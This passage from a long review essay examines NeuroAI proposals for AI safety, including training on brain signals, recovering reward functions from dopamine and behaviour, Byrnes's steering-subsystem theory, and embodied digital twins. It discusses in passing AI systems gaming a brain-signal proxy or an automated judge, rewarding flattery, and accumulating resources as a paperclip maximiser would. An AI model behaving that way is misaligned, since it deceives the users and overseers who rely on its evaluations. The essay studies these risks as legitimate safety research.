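and read the bar as "given". Nobody has measured it for any of these methods. It could be far below the decoding rate, and a low value could still be worth paying for if the missing information mattered enough.

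### When behaviour isn't enough

The better argument for brain data is that some mental states don't show in behaviour, however much behavioural data is collected. Mineault and colleagues give intent, trust, malice and duplicity as examples. A user who tells a chatbot that its answer was helpful may just be polite, and collecting more ratings from polite users won't reveal what they think.

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at people who cannot give ratings because of conditions such as motor neurone disease. The researchers recorded EEG from ten healthy volunteers while each judged 130 AI-generated images as satisfying or not. Their best decoder predicted these judgements from the EEG with about 81% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They then used the decoder to decide whether an image generator should try again,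 without changing the generator's weights. A button costs less and is more accurate, but the decoder may be very useful for someone who can't press one.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, make the broadest case for fine-tuning on brain data. The title refers to mental functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from it, such as noticing that a plan is failing or sensing what someone else feels. The paper surveys 21 large human brain-imaging datasets and finds that most cover vision and language, which AI already handles well. Most existing studies of cognitive dark matter are small and short.

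"NeuroAI for AI Safety" proposes collecting three kinds of data: the hidden variables in psychologists' models of behaviour, traces of thinking such as eye movements and spoken commentary, and brain recordings. It suggests using the same games for all three, so that researchers can test directly whether brain data add anything to the two cheaper kinds.

They say nobody knows how much neural data such training requires, and suggest about 500 hours as a first milestone. They chose that number because neuroscience datasets of about that size are widely reused, so it is weak evidence of how much data an AI model needs. Still, at $600 an hour, the scanning would cost about $300,000, which is cheap for a test of whether to spend much more.

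The purpose has also changed since the 2024 roadmap, which preferred projects that would improve safety more than capability. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola mainly want to reduce the odd gaps in AI's abilities, for example by improving lifelong learning and helping models adapt faster to new rules. These changes would improve capability at least as much as safety. The three acknowledge that ordinary AI research may close the gaps before neuroscience can contribute.

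### Gaming the brain signal

A brain signal is a proxy, and a model trained on a proxy tends to exploit its errors. Take a decoder like the one that Zhang and colleagues built, and suppose it mistakes dissatisfaction for satisfaction 20% of the time. If a generator produces five bad images in a row and stops at the first one that the decoder accepts, the chance that it stops on a bad image is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

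if the errors are independent. A system that used the signal for training could do worse, because it could learn what kind of image fools the decoder. The 81% is also a favourable figure, since Zhang and colleagues excluded trials in which people changed their minds.

Brain signals can also be misread. The same brain region can become active for many reasons, so a signal that accompanies lying in one experiment may reflect effort or anxiety in another. The equipment adds errors too. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) notes that EEG signals are often brief and prone to artefacts, and explores fNIRS as a complementary way to judge an AI agent's performance from an observer's brain activity. However, fNIRS has the lowest rate in the roadmap's survey.

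Before brain-tuning, speech models predicted activity in the brain's higher language areas mostly from simple features of sound. This was a shortcut, so a good score didn't mean that the models represented meaning. Moussa and colleagues measured reliance on the shortcut by removing those features from the models' activity and seeing how much the predictions worsened. The predictions worsened less after tuning, so brain-tuning had reduced that reliance, at least for the four kinds of sound feature tested.

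This kind of check works when researchers can list the likely shortcuts in advance. The check would be much harder to do for a signal of satisfaction or trust. Flattery can produce real satisfaction, so even a perfectly accurate decoder would reward a chatbot for flattering its users. A brain signal might also capture people's reactions before they have thought about whether the answer was good, whereas a written rating gives them time to reconsider.

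## Inferring the brain's reward and loss functions

A chatbot trained on signals of satisfaction learns to please its users. Mineault and colleagues propose instead to infer the brain's loss and reward functions and train AI on those that support cooperation and caution, leaving out those that lead to aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy.

The idea builds on a 2019 paper in which Blake Richards and colleagues argued that neuroscientists should describe a brain the way engineers describe an artificial network, by its architecture, learning rules and loss functions. An engineer could in principle move a loss function from a brain to a computer because, unlike the architecture and learning rules, it doesn't depend heavily on the brain's cells and chemistry.

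Mineault and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a thought experiment in which a very capable machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips, turns everything into paperclips, including people. A machine with prosocial rewards would avoid causing suffering. A machine with a drive that fades as it is satisfied, like thirst, would stop after making enough paperclips. Mineault and colleagues don't want to copy human motivation exactly, partly because species that compete for the same niche tend to come into conflict. For instance, a machine with a human desire for status would presumably compete with people for it.

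### Comparing networks with the brain

Researchers can look for the brain's loss functions by training networks on different tasks and comparing their internal activity with brain recordings. If a network trained to label objects predicts a brain area's activity much better than one trained to judge distances, that area is probably learning a task closer to labelling.

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes Brain-Score, the best-known benchmark for such comparisons. Researchers show the same images to a monkey and a network. A program then finds the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches the responses at each recording site in the monkey's brain, and tests it on images left out of the fitting. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses at the typical site, usually divided by the highest correlation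 that the noise allows.

Mineault and colleagues plotted Brain-Scores for vision on nine datasets and found that the scores had barely risen in six years, while image classifiers had improved greatly. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) compared 135 networks and found that as they became more accurate on ImageNet, they got worse at predicting the responses of neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT).

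Bigger networks and more images don't solve this. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 models under controlled conditions. Similarity to neurons levelled off at about 0.48, where 1 is a perfect score. Similarity to the way people recognise objects kept rising, along the curve

S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where C is the computing power used for training, in units of 10 trillion operations. This curve approaches a perfect score, but very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computing power.

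Scores for how well models predict brain activity mostly don't separate good objectives from bad ones. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared 224 models using 1.8 billion regressions in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Models with very different objectives predicted the brain almost equally well when other factors were the same, and the choice of training images made the largest difference. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) found that different architectures also scored similarly, with a standard deviation below 0.03.

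Mineault and colleagues also cite a language study in which a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to English podcasts. The listeners spoke only English, so they were not translating from German.

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation. They broke down the activity of nine networks into independent patterns of variation. The networks had the same architecture but were trained on different tasks, such as labelling objects, detecting rotated images and solving jigsaw puzzles. Most patterns were specific to one network and had no counterpart in human fMRI. The patterns shared with the brain were mainly those that every network had learned. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these common patterns had little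 effect on its similarity to the brain. A high similarity score therefore seems to mean mainly that a network has learned what almost any network learns from natural photos.

A network's score can change even when its task stays the same and its answers barely change. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, moved a trained network's weights in directions that barely affect its output. By choosing among those directions, they moved its score for IT between 0.618 and 0.719, while its top answer stayed the same on at least 94% of images. That range is wider than the range across seven different architectures, which was about 0.075. The network's range was 0.039 on images and recording sites not used to choose the directions, which is a fairer figure but still about half the range across architectures.

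*Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* offers some evidence to the contrary. It compared networks trained on 23 tasks with the same architecture and images, so that only the objective differed. Networks trained on tasks that involve the meaning of a scene matched V4 best. Such comparisons can apparently separate broad families of objectives when researchers control everything else, but they are far from recovering a loss function that an engineer could use.

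Mineault and colleagues suggest that the tested models are too similar, the benchmarks don't distinguish well between them, and small changes in the analysis can reorder the rankings. They recommend choosing images for which rival models make different predictions, testing a much wider range of objectives, and checking the results by intervening in real circuits. These are sensible improvements for neuroscience. The larger limitation for safety is that nearly all this work concerns perception, because we could know exactly what the visual cortex learns to do without knowing what people care about.

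### Recovering reward from dopamine

The brain's reward system is a more direct place to look. Many neurons that release dopamine fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected, and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. They appear to signal the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. In reinforcement learning, the standard formula for it is

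d = r + gV(s') − V(s)

Here s is the situation before an event, s' is the situation after it, and r is the reward the event brings. V(s) is the total reward the animal expects from s onward. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each event, the animal moves V(s) a little in the direction of d, so its expectations improve.

Mineault and colleagues suggest running the formula backwards to estimate the reward:

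r = d − gV(s') + V(s)

Suppose a thirsty mouse hears a tone that usually comes before water, and expects 5 units of reward from then on. After it drinks, it expects 2 more units. If the discount factor g is 0.9 and the dopamine neurons signal an error of 1.2, the drink was worth 1.2 − 0.9 × 2 + 5 = 4.4 units.

The trouble is that this requires V, and a recording of prediction errors doesn't include it. Let F be any function that assigns a number to each situation, and imagine a second mouse with the reward

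r* = r + gF(s') − F(s)

When the second mouse adds up its discounted future rewards, the +gF(s') from each step cancels the −F from the next step, because the next step carries one more factor of g. Only the −F(s) from the starting situation is left, so V*(s) = V(s) − F(s). (This assumes that F doesn't grow without limit, and is zero wherever an episode ends.) The second mouse's prediction error is then

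d* = r + gF(s') − F(s) + g[V(s') − F(s')] − [V(s) − F(s)] = r + gV(s') − V(s) = d

If F is 3 before the drink and 1 after it, the second mouse gets a reward of 4.4 + 0.9 − 3 = 2.3. It expected 2 units before the drink and expects 1 after it, so its error is 2.3 + 0.9 − 2 = 1.2, the same as before. Since F can be anything, infinitely many reward functions fit the same dopamine recording.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this change to the reward "potential shaping" and cites a 1999 proof that it never affects which behaviour is best. So the ambiguity would be harmless in a machine that planned perfectly and discounted the future exactly as the animal does, but it may not be harmless in a machine with a different discount factor.

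For example, an animal might care about a companion's distress, D, in either of two ways. It could feel rewarded when the distress falls, with r = D(s) − D(s'), or it could feel a small penalty for as long as the distress lasts, with r = −(1 − g)D(s'). These rewards differ by gF(s') − F(s), with F = −D, so they produce identical prediction errors, and dopamine recordings could not show which one the animal has. If an engineer gives the first reward to a machine that doesn't discount the future, its total reward is the distress at the start minus the distress at the end, so it earns no more by helping today than by helping next year. Under the second reward, every extra day of distress would lower its total.

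The ambiguity also makes it harder to leave out unwanted drives, because shaping can move reward from one moment to another. Someone searching the recovered function for a reward for aggression might find it attached to a harmless earlier step, or spread across several.

An independent measurement of V would remove the ambiguity. If an animal had no expectations in a completely new situation, V would be 0 before and after the event, and the error would equal the reward. But animals generalise from past experience, so researchers could rarely be sure that V was zero. Dopamine neurons also don't all signal the same thing. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay by Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research, describes about 20 kinds in the fruit fly that respond to different combinations of features of the fly's internal state.

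### Inferring reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function that would explain an agent's behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to obtain reward functions for artificial agents. The NeuroAI proposal has the same two aims.

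Behaviour is even more ambiguous than dopamine as evidence of a person's reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if every action has the same reward, all behaviour is optimal, so such a reward function fits anything a person does. An algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour therefore needs a criterion for favouring more informative reward functions.

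It also has to assume how rational the person is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most methods assume a person does what is best for them, with some random error. In a common version, the odds of choosing tea over coffee are

odds = e^(b × (value of tea − value of coffee))

where b measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Someone who chooses tea 73% of the time has odds of about 2.7, so the exponent is 1. If b is 1, tea is worth 1 unit more than coffee. If b is 0.1, the person is careless and tea is worth 10 units more. If b is −1, the person actually prefers coffee and tends to choose badly. Nothing in the choices themselves favours one of these explanations.

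People also depart from the model in systematic ways. Most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that people give the immediate future extra weight. Someone may decide in the morning to save money and then spend it that evening. An algorithm that assumes a constant rate has to treat this as a change in what the person wants, though it may be a lapse they regret.

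Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that rules out the most obvious way to learn a person's reward and irrationality together, which is to look for the simplest joint explanation of their behaviour. An algorithm that does this will always have degenerate solutions available, which fit the data without capturing what the person wants.

More varied data can help identify the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that, under one standard model of noisy choice, an observer can recover an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it act in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. Researchers can't change a person's discount factor, but they could have someone play many different games. However, the proof assumes that the choice model is correct, and it isn't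 for people.

Brain data might help distinguish a person's mistakes from their preferences. If someone picks coffee and their dopamine neurons then signal that it was worse than expected, the choice was more likely a mistake than a preference. Mineault and colleagues recommend combining inverse reinforcement learning with neural signals in this way, and note that earlier studies inferred the reward from behaviour alone and only afterwards compared it with brain activity. Combining the two seems the most promising use of dopamine recordings, because behaviour and neural signals are ambiguous in different ways. Mineault and colleagues also point out that the methods work only for small, simple problems, and that human reward studies mostly use gambling tasks that isolate one mechanism at a time. These tasks give little information about affection or the wish to help someone.

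### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, whose essays on brain-like AGI helped bring neuroscience into safety research, is doubtful about inverse reinforcement learning and would rather study the circuits that compute the reward. In a discussion of *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes guesses that algorithms compatible with inverse reinforcement learning would be much less powerful than brain-like AGI, and isn't convinced that a machine that wants whatever a particular person wants right now would be much progress.

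Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and most of the striatum, and makes up roughly 96% of the brain by Byrnes's estimate. It starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its largely innate circuits supply the rewards and other training signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns.

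On this view, the place to look for human values is the brain's innate circuits, not the adult cortex, which a lifetime of learning has made too complicated to interpret. The innate circuits should be simpler, and every adult motive developed from them.

Marblestone illustrates the remaining puzzle with the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The hypothalamus presumably helps produce the bad feeling, but it does not represent the concept of a scientist, and the genome could not have specified which neurons in the cortex would come to do so.

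Byrnes proposes that the brain has learned circuits called Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one thing the steering subsystem is about to trigger, such as crying, flinching or a reward. Connections that improve the prediction get stronger, and the others weaken. After enough experience, thinking about a situation can activate the relevant Thought Assessor, and the steering subsystem can respond to that prediction without representing the situation.

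Laughter is one of the best-developed examples. Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is basically safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this reaction. As the child's model of the world grows, the same circuit starts responding to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke about an awkward dinner. Experiments on tickled rats have found circuits for the innate part, but the step from tickling to jokes remains a hypothesis.

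Marblestone cites several pieces of evidence for the wider theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many specific rules into those regions and a general learning method into the cortex. Other laboratories have identified hypothalamic neurons in mice that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animals to seek company. The cell-type evidence is suggestive, but the hypothalamus also controls temperature, hunger and hormones, and it might need many cell types for those functions alone. The Asterisk essay concedes that neither the biology nor the algorithms in Byrnes's account of social instincts are fully worked out.

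In 2025, Byrnes began asking other researchers, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, to help work out what kind of reward function would lead an AGI to care about people's welfare for its own sake. A companion post, *Reward Function Design*, cites human social instincts as proof that some reward functions produce agents that aren't ruthless. Byrnes wants to find the general principle behind these instincts and apply it to machines. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, which announces a substantial revision of the original essays, also treats reward function design as central to the problem. In July 2026, Byrnes described reinforcement learning combined with search as "a terrifying way to build AGI" in a set of answers to common questions.

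Byrnes describes a problem and a promising example, but doesn't offer a reward function that anyone could install. The work is valuable mainly because it turns a vague hope about human nature into specific questions for neuroscientists.

### The case for mapping reward circuits

Marblestone reaches a similar position from neuroscience. Marblestone argues that modern AI has largely mastered architectures and learning rules, two of the three ingredients that Richards and colleagues listed, but that researchers have explored training signals much less, while evolution has had a very long time to work on them. In 2016, Marblestone proposed that the brain uses many specialised cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. To find them, Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. This is the reasoning behind the proposal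 to map the brains of five small mammals.

Sarma and Hay's theory of mammalian values divides human values into emotional drives shared with other mammals, human reasoning, and the products of social and cultural history. Byrnes would build the innate drives into a machine as its own reward, whereas Sarma and Hay would use them as the machine's starting guess about what people want. That guess could reduce the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, because a machine that started from the assumption that mammals value their companions would rate some explanations of behaviour as much more likely than others. This approach also seems safer than Byrnes's, since a machine needs to model jealousy to predict people but does not need jealousy among its own drives.

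### Drives that fade, change and learn

Even a complete map of the brain's reward circuits would not yield one fixed formula for reward, because people constantly balance different drives against each other. Mineault and colleagues list drives for food, water, sleep, sex, parental care, affection and social recognition.

Many drives are also homeostatic, meaning they weaken as the need is met. Suppose a mouse's discomfort is the square of the number of sips it lacks, and the reward for a sip is the drop in discomfort. A mouse that is three sips short gets 9 − 4 = 5 units from the first sip, 3 from the second, 1 from the third and −1 from a fourth. The same sip can therefore have any of these rewards, and a researcher who didn't know how thirsty the mouse was could not work out the reward rule.

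This kind of drive might restrain the paperclip machine, but not every human drive works this way. Hunger never switches off completely, probably because the body can store fat. Mineault and colleagues cite speculation that the brain handles money through the same pathways as such non-saturating rewards. If so, satiety may not limit the drive to accumulate resources, which matters most for AI safety. Even a person who has drunk enough may want to secure a lifetime supply of water. Similarly, a capable machine could seize a great deal just to guarantee modest future needs.

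Rewards also change with age and social setting. A toddler, a teenager and a new parent respond differently to the same baby, so researchers would have to choose whose reward function to copy and at what stage of life.

Birdsong shows how a reward can depend on something the animal has learned. A young songbird memorises an adult tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. Cortex-like areas of its brain compare each attempt with the memory and pass the result to dopamine neurons, which fire in bursts when the song sounds better than expected and pause when it sounds worse. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the bird performs the song as it has already learned it.

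Songbirds learn to sing well without being given food for it. Their reward is internal and depends on a standard learned from a tutor. Songbird studies are some of the best support for this line of research, because scientists have traced that learned standard to dopamine. Mineault and colleagues think that people may acquire cultural and aesthetic values in a similar way. But the songbird work also suggests that innate circuits contain only part of what determines the reward, since a researcher who mapped them perfectly might find an instruction to copy the tutor but not the song itself.

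### Would human drives give a machine human values?

An AI system with human drives could still develop values that no human has, just as two birds with the same instinct learn different songs from different tutors. People develop their values over a long childhood, in bodies that tire and get hurt, while an AI system might learn mostly from text and run as thousands of copies.

In a child, the Thought Assessor that predicts a compassionate reaction learns from years of contact with living people who cry, smile and answer back. People respond to pictures too, but in a machine that learned from the internet, the best predictor of the same signal might be a picture of a smiling face. A powerful system could then work very hard to produce such pictures.

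Byrnes and Marblestone can reply that they hope to find a principle that engineers could adapt to another kind of learner, rather than copy the brain exactly. Developers also control an AI system's training far more closely than parents control a childhood, and could test many versions before releasing one. This is a fair reply, but it depends on someone finding the principle, and human instincts are an existence proof only for learners and surroundings like ours. Even there the record is poor, since people who behave terribly have much the same drives as everyone else. Marblestone accepts that a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

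A commenter on *We need a field of reward function design* argued that a very capable system will tend towards extreme solutions if it optimises a single number hard enough, however well that number is designed. On this view, the reward function is only one part of a safe design, along with the training data, constraints on the system and tools for inspecting it. A defender of reward function design could answer that the brain balances many drives, and that most people don't pursue one at the expense of all the others. That helps somewhat, but people do exploit their own reward systems when they can, with drugs and junk food, and a more capable agent would have more ways to do it.

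Leaving out the bad drives may also be harder than it sounds. A mother mouse attacks intruders to protect her pups, so a circuit for aggression can be part of parental care. Anger at cheats may help people cooperate. Removing such a drive would also change everything the machine learned under its influence, in ways that would be hard to predict from the wiring. Researchers could start studying this now by removing drives one at a time from simulated agents and watching how the agents treat each other, which would cost much less than mapping a brain.

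The value of the work also depends on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes expects language models to fall short of AGI, and expects developers to move towards continual learning with an explicit reward function, as in the brain. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models are enough for AGI, Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety. That may be slightly too pessimistic, because developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning, and somebody has to choose the rewards. But a language model has already learned a lot about human values from text before this training begins, so it needs a steering subsystem less to get started. Marblestone also expects the necessary brain-mapping projects to take more than a few years to produce results, and developers may have settled on their own methods by then.

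## Large-scale brain recording and simulated animals

Most of the roadmap's proposals need far more brain data than anyone has collected. The shared core of a sensory digital twin improves very slowly with more recordings, and the first brain-tuned speech models learned from only 6.4 hours of scans per listener. Mineault and colleagues point out that if a model's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, steady improvement requires exponentially growing datasets. Progress on these proposals therefore depends heavily on how quickly recording technology improves.

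### How fast recording is growing

Ian Stevenson, a neuroscientist, estimated that the number of neurons researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles every seven years, and later revised this to six. Mineault and colleagues used a language model to find more papers and fitted a trend to recordings made since 1990. They estimated doubling times of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging. If both trends continue, electrode recordings of 10,000 neurons will be commonplace in 2035, and calcium imaging will reach 10 million neurons.

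If the number recorded doubles every d years, getting from 10,000 neurons to the 70 million or so in a mouse brain takes

d × log₂(70,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 12.8 × d years

At the present rate, this step would take about 66 years, until roughly 2101. At the two-year doubling time that the roadmap considers achievable, it would take about 26 years, until 2061. For a human brain, with 86 billion neurons, the wait after 2035 would be about 120 years at the present rate and 46 years at the faster one.

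The outlook for imaging is much better in theory, since going from 10 million neurons to 70 million would take under five years. But brain tissue scatters light, which makes the deeper parts of a mouse brain hard to image. Mineault and colleagues expect that as imaging approaches whole-brain coverage, progress will come more from cleaner signals than from higher neuron counts.

Researchers may not need to record every neuron. Neurons tend to be active in coordinated patterns, so a smaller number of independent patterns, or dimensions, can describe most of a brain's activity. Mineault and colleagues estimated about 30 dimensions for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and hundreds for young zebrafish. For mice they could only extrapolate, and their estimates ranged from 10,000 to 1 million.

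The timeline depends heavily on which estimate is right, because a recording needs at least as many neurons as there are dimensions. On the low estimate, 10,000 neurons might be just enough, and electrodes should be able to record that many by 2035. On the high estimate, electrodes would need another 35 years at the current rate. Imaging has already recorded up to a million neurons at once in mice, though with slower and blurrier signals.

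The estimates also depend on what the animals were doing. A mouse with its head held still in front of a screen is unlikely to produce the patterns of activity it would use to court a mate or fight off a rival. This is a major reason the roadmap calls for long recordings during natural behaviour. It recommends wireless devices that can record many neurons in freely moving animals, cameras that track the posture of several animals at once, and enclosures that researchers can rebuild accurately in simulation. Durable implants would let a laboratory record from the same animal well beyond a single session, and functional ultrasound would cover more of the brain but without resolving single neurons.

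Existing public data are less varied than their size suggests. Mineault and colleagues counted around 100,000 hours of freely available brain recordings. The largest share of those hours comes from electrodes in epilepsy patients, whom doctors typically monitor for about a week. Recordings of single neurons in animals total about 3.3 million neuron-hours, equivalent to recording 10,000 neurons for 330 hours. Ten datasets contain more than 94% of that total, and nearly all ten come from zebrafish and mice.

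### Predicting the next brain state

A foundation model of neural activity is a large network that researchers train on many recordings and then adapt to new animals or tasks. Many of these models learn to predict the next moment of activity from earlier activity, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

Brain data are harder to pool than text because a neuron in one mouse has no exact counterpart in another. A model trained on several animals has to learn to translate each one's recordings into a common form. Researchers have done this with spikes, fMRI, MEG and electrical signals from muscles, among other data. OmniMouse, trained on 73 mice, is one of the largest such models.

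Mineault and colleagues expect that researchers will have to build the multi-species models that the roadmap recommends by combining many partial recordings from rodents, primates and people, since nobody can record any of these brains all at once.

When a rat turns its head, it sees something new, which changes its brain activity and then what it does next. Even a very good model leaves out this loop if it is trained only to continue a recording. To run such a model for long, researchers have to give it a body and an environment.

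### Embodied digital twins

An embodied digital twin is a model of an animal's brain activity and behaviour that runs in a simulated body and environment. It aims to reproduce what the brain does without copying its circuits in detail. Nobody has built a complete one, but Mineault and colleagues describe how the parts would fit together:

1. A sensory digital twin, or something simpler such as a virtual camera behind each eye, turns the simulated scene into signals for the brain model.
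2. A model trained on recordings and behaviour predicts the next brain state and the next movement.
3. A physics simulator works out how the body moves, what it touches and what it senses next.
4. Further training inside the simulation prepares the model for situations that are rare in the recordings.

Mineault and colleagues compare the last step to the way developers turn a language model into a chatbot, first training it to imitate human text and then fine-tuning it. The comparison is somewhat worrying for safety, because training on recordings pushes the model towards behaving like the animal, but reinforcement learning in a simulator pushes it towards whatever earns reward, including tricks no animal would use. The more a twin relies on reinforcement learning for its abilities, the less reason there is to expect it to keep the animal's good qualities.

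Judging a simulation's accuracy is also difficult. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who wrote an early roadmap for simulating brains, proposed that the simulation's state should stay within a fixed distance of the real brain's at all future times. But brains may be chaotic enough that tiny differences grow quickly. If an error starts at a millionth the size of the signal and doubles every tenth of a second, it will be as large as the signal after two seconds, and even an excellent model would fail the test.

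In the embodied Turing test, which Zador and colleagues proposed in their call for NeuroAI funding, a judge watches a virtual animal and tries to tell whether its behaviour differs from that of a living one. A virtual beaver has to do the kinds of things beavers do, including in places unlike those it was trained in, but it doesn't have to reproduce exactly what a particular beaver did on a particular day. Mineault and colleagues propose adding tests of how the virtual animal learns and whether new skills interfere with old ones.

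They also suggest automating the judge so the test can run at scale, and warn that a model could then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The test also has a problem as a measure of safety, because a twin that behaves normally in 9,999 scenes out of 10,000 and does something terrible in the last one would almost certainly pass.

### The virtual rat

In the most relevant experiment so far, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (*A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, 2025) recorded neurons in rats' motor cortex and part of the striatum, two areas involved in movement. They also tracked the rats' whole bodies as they moved around an open space, and trained an artificial network to make a simulated rat body copy the same movements.

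The network had to solve inverse dynamics, which means finding the forces that would produce a given movement. To lift a paw by a centimetre, for instance, it had to account for the paw's weight and position. According to *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of this research, the activity inside the network matched the real neurons better than rival accounts of what those neurons represent did.

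The paper first appeared in June 2024. A 2025 correction fixed a software bug that had excluded many neurons, which increased the sample from 1,249 to 2,654 neurons in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. The results held in the larger sample, with similar effect sizes.

The network was trained only on movements captured by cameras, not on brain recordings. A body and a task were apparently enough to make it work somewhat like the rat's motor system. This gives some support to the idea that bodies constrain minds, but it also makes expensive brain implants harder to justify as a source of training data.

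### Flies, worms and longer runs

The original system needed a large computing cluster. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free version that runs on a single graphics processor and trains in 6 to 20 hours, and applied it to a rat, a fruit fly, a worm, a stick insect and a mouse's front leg. A separate paper, *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, uses the same platform to study how a mouse reaches.

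The controller has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the real animal's next few poses into a short list of numbers, which the team calls a motor intention. The decoder combines the motor intention with input from the simulated senses and sends commands to the joints or muscles. Training rewards the controller for keeping the simulated body close to the real animal's pose.

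The virtual rat typically stayed within about 10 millimetres of its target, less than 5% of a rat's body length. Training on about 14 minutes of recorded movement was enough for it to copy new movements nearly as well as those in the training data. It had trained on five-second clips, but about 75% of longer runs were still on track after 30 seconds and 40% after two minutes. If runs kept failing at the rate seen between those two times, about 1 in 70 would last ten minutes.

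Throughout these runs, the encoder received the poses that a real rat was about to adopt. The virtual rat didn't decide to groom itself or explore a corner, so it models how a rat carries out a movement but not why the rat makes it. An embodied digital twin would need to model both.

Zhang and colleagues took one step in that direction by keeping the decoder, replacing the encoder with a new network, and training that network to get the simulated rat out of a bowl of uneven ground. The rat moved more naturally than it might have otherwise, because the new network could control it only through a decoder that had learned from real rats.

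Other groups have built simulated animals for different purposes. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) lists 2025 studies of a whole-body fruit fly that learns by imitation, feedback in worm locomotion, and zebrafish escape swims in water of different viscosities. A 2026 model controls a simulated fly with a network based on the fly's wiring map.

Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe several shortcomings of these simulations. Most simulated bodies are made of rigid parts and lack realistic muscles and sense organs. Researchers often have to guess how strongly each muscle or motor responds to a command, because this is hard to measure. Air and water are also still difficult to simulate, which is a problem for models of animals that fly or swim. Wang-Chen and Ramdya reserve the term "digital twin" for a model of one particular animal that continually updates from new measurements, a standard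 none of these simulations would meet.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest new recording effort is in humans. Scientists at Stanford plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and use it to train a model of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The project launched on 2 November.

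That is 140 hours per person, more than 20 times what each listener contributed to the first brain-tuned speech models. The total is 28 times the 500-hour milestone that Mineault, Griffiths and Escola suggested.

*University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) describes a project that will combine a very powerful fMRI scanner, to locate brain activity precisely, with a wearable MEG helmet, to time it precisely. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, which runs the project, plans ten rounds of experiments. In the first, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced, with each machine recording in turn. On 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants.

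The institute's boldest idea is that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, along with people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in more detail than either machine can measure. It hopes the detail will rival that of recordings from electrodes inside the brain. This seems optimistic. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. If half of them respond to faces and the other half to houses, swapping the two halves would leave the scanner's reading unchanged. Timing and behaviour can distinguish the two arrangements only if the arrangements would produce different timing or behaviour, and often they wouldn't. The team could test the idea by comparing the model's predictions with recordings from patients who already have electrodes.

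The Transmitter notes that the project's scientific value and feasibility remain in question. More generally, according to the University of Warwick, researchers who reviewed the prospects for digital twin brains think such a twin is limited by how much of an individual living brain anyone can observe and keep updating in the model, not by how many neurons a computer can simulate.

The Human Brain Project is also a discouraging precedent. It set out to recreate a human brain on a computer within ten years and won a billion euros from the European Union. A year later, according to Scientific American, more than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting to its vision and leadership. Stanford's plan is less vulnerable to this kind of failure because it fits a model to measurements instead of trying to build a brain from its cells. The institute has also promised to share the data,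 which would be useful even if the model were disappointing.

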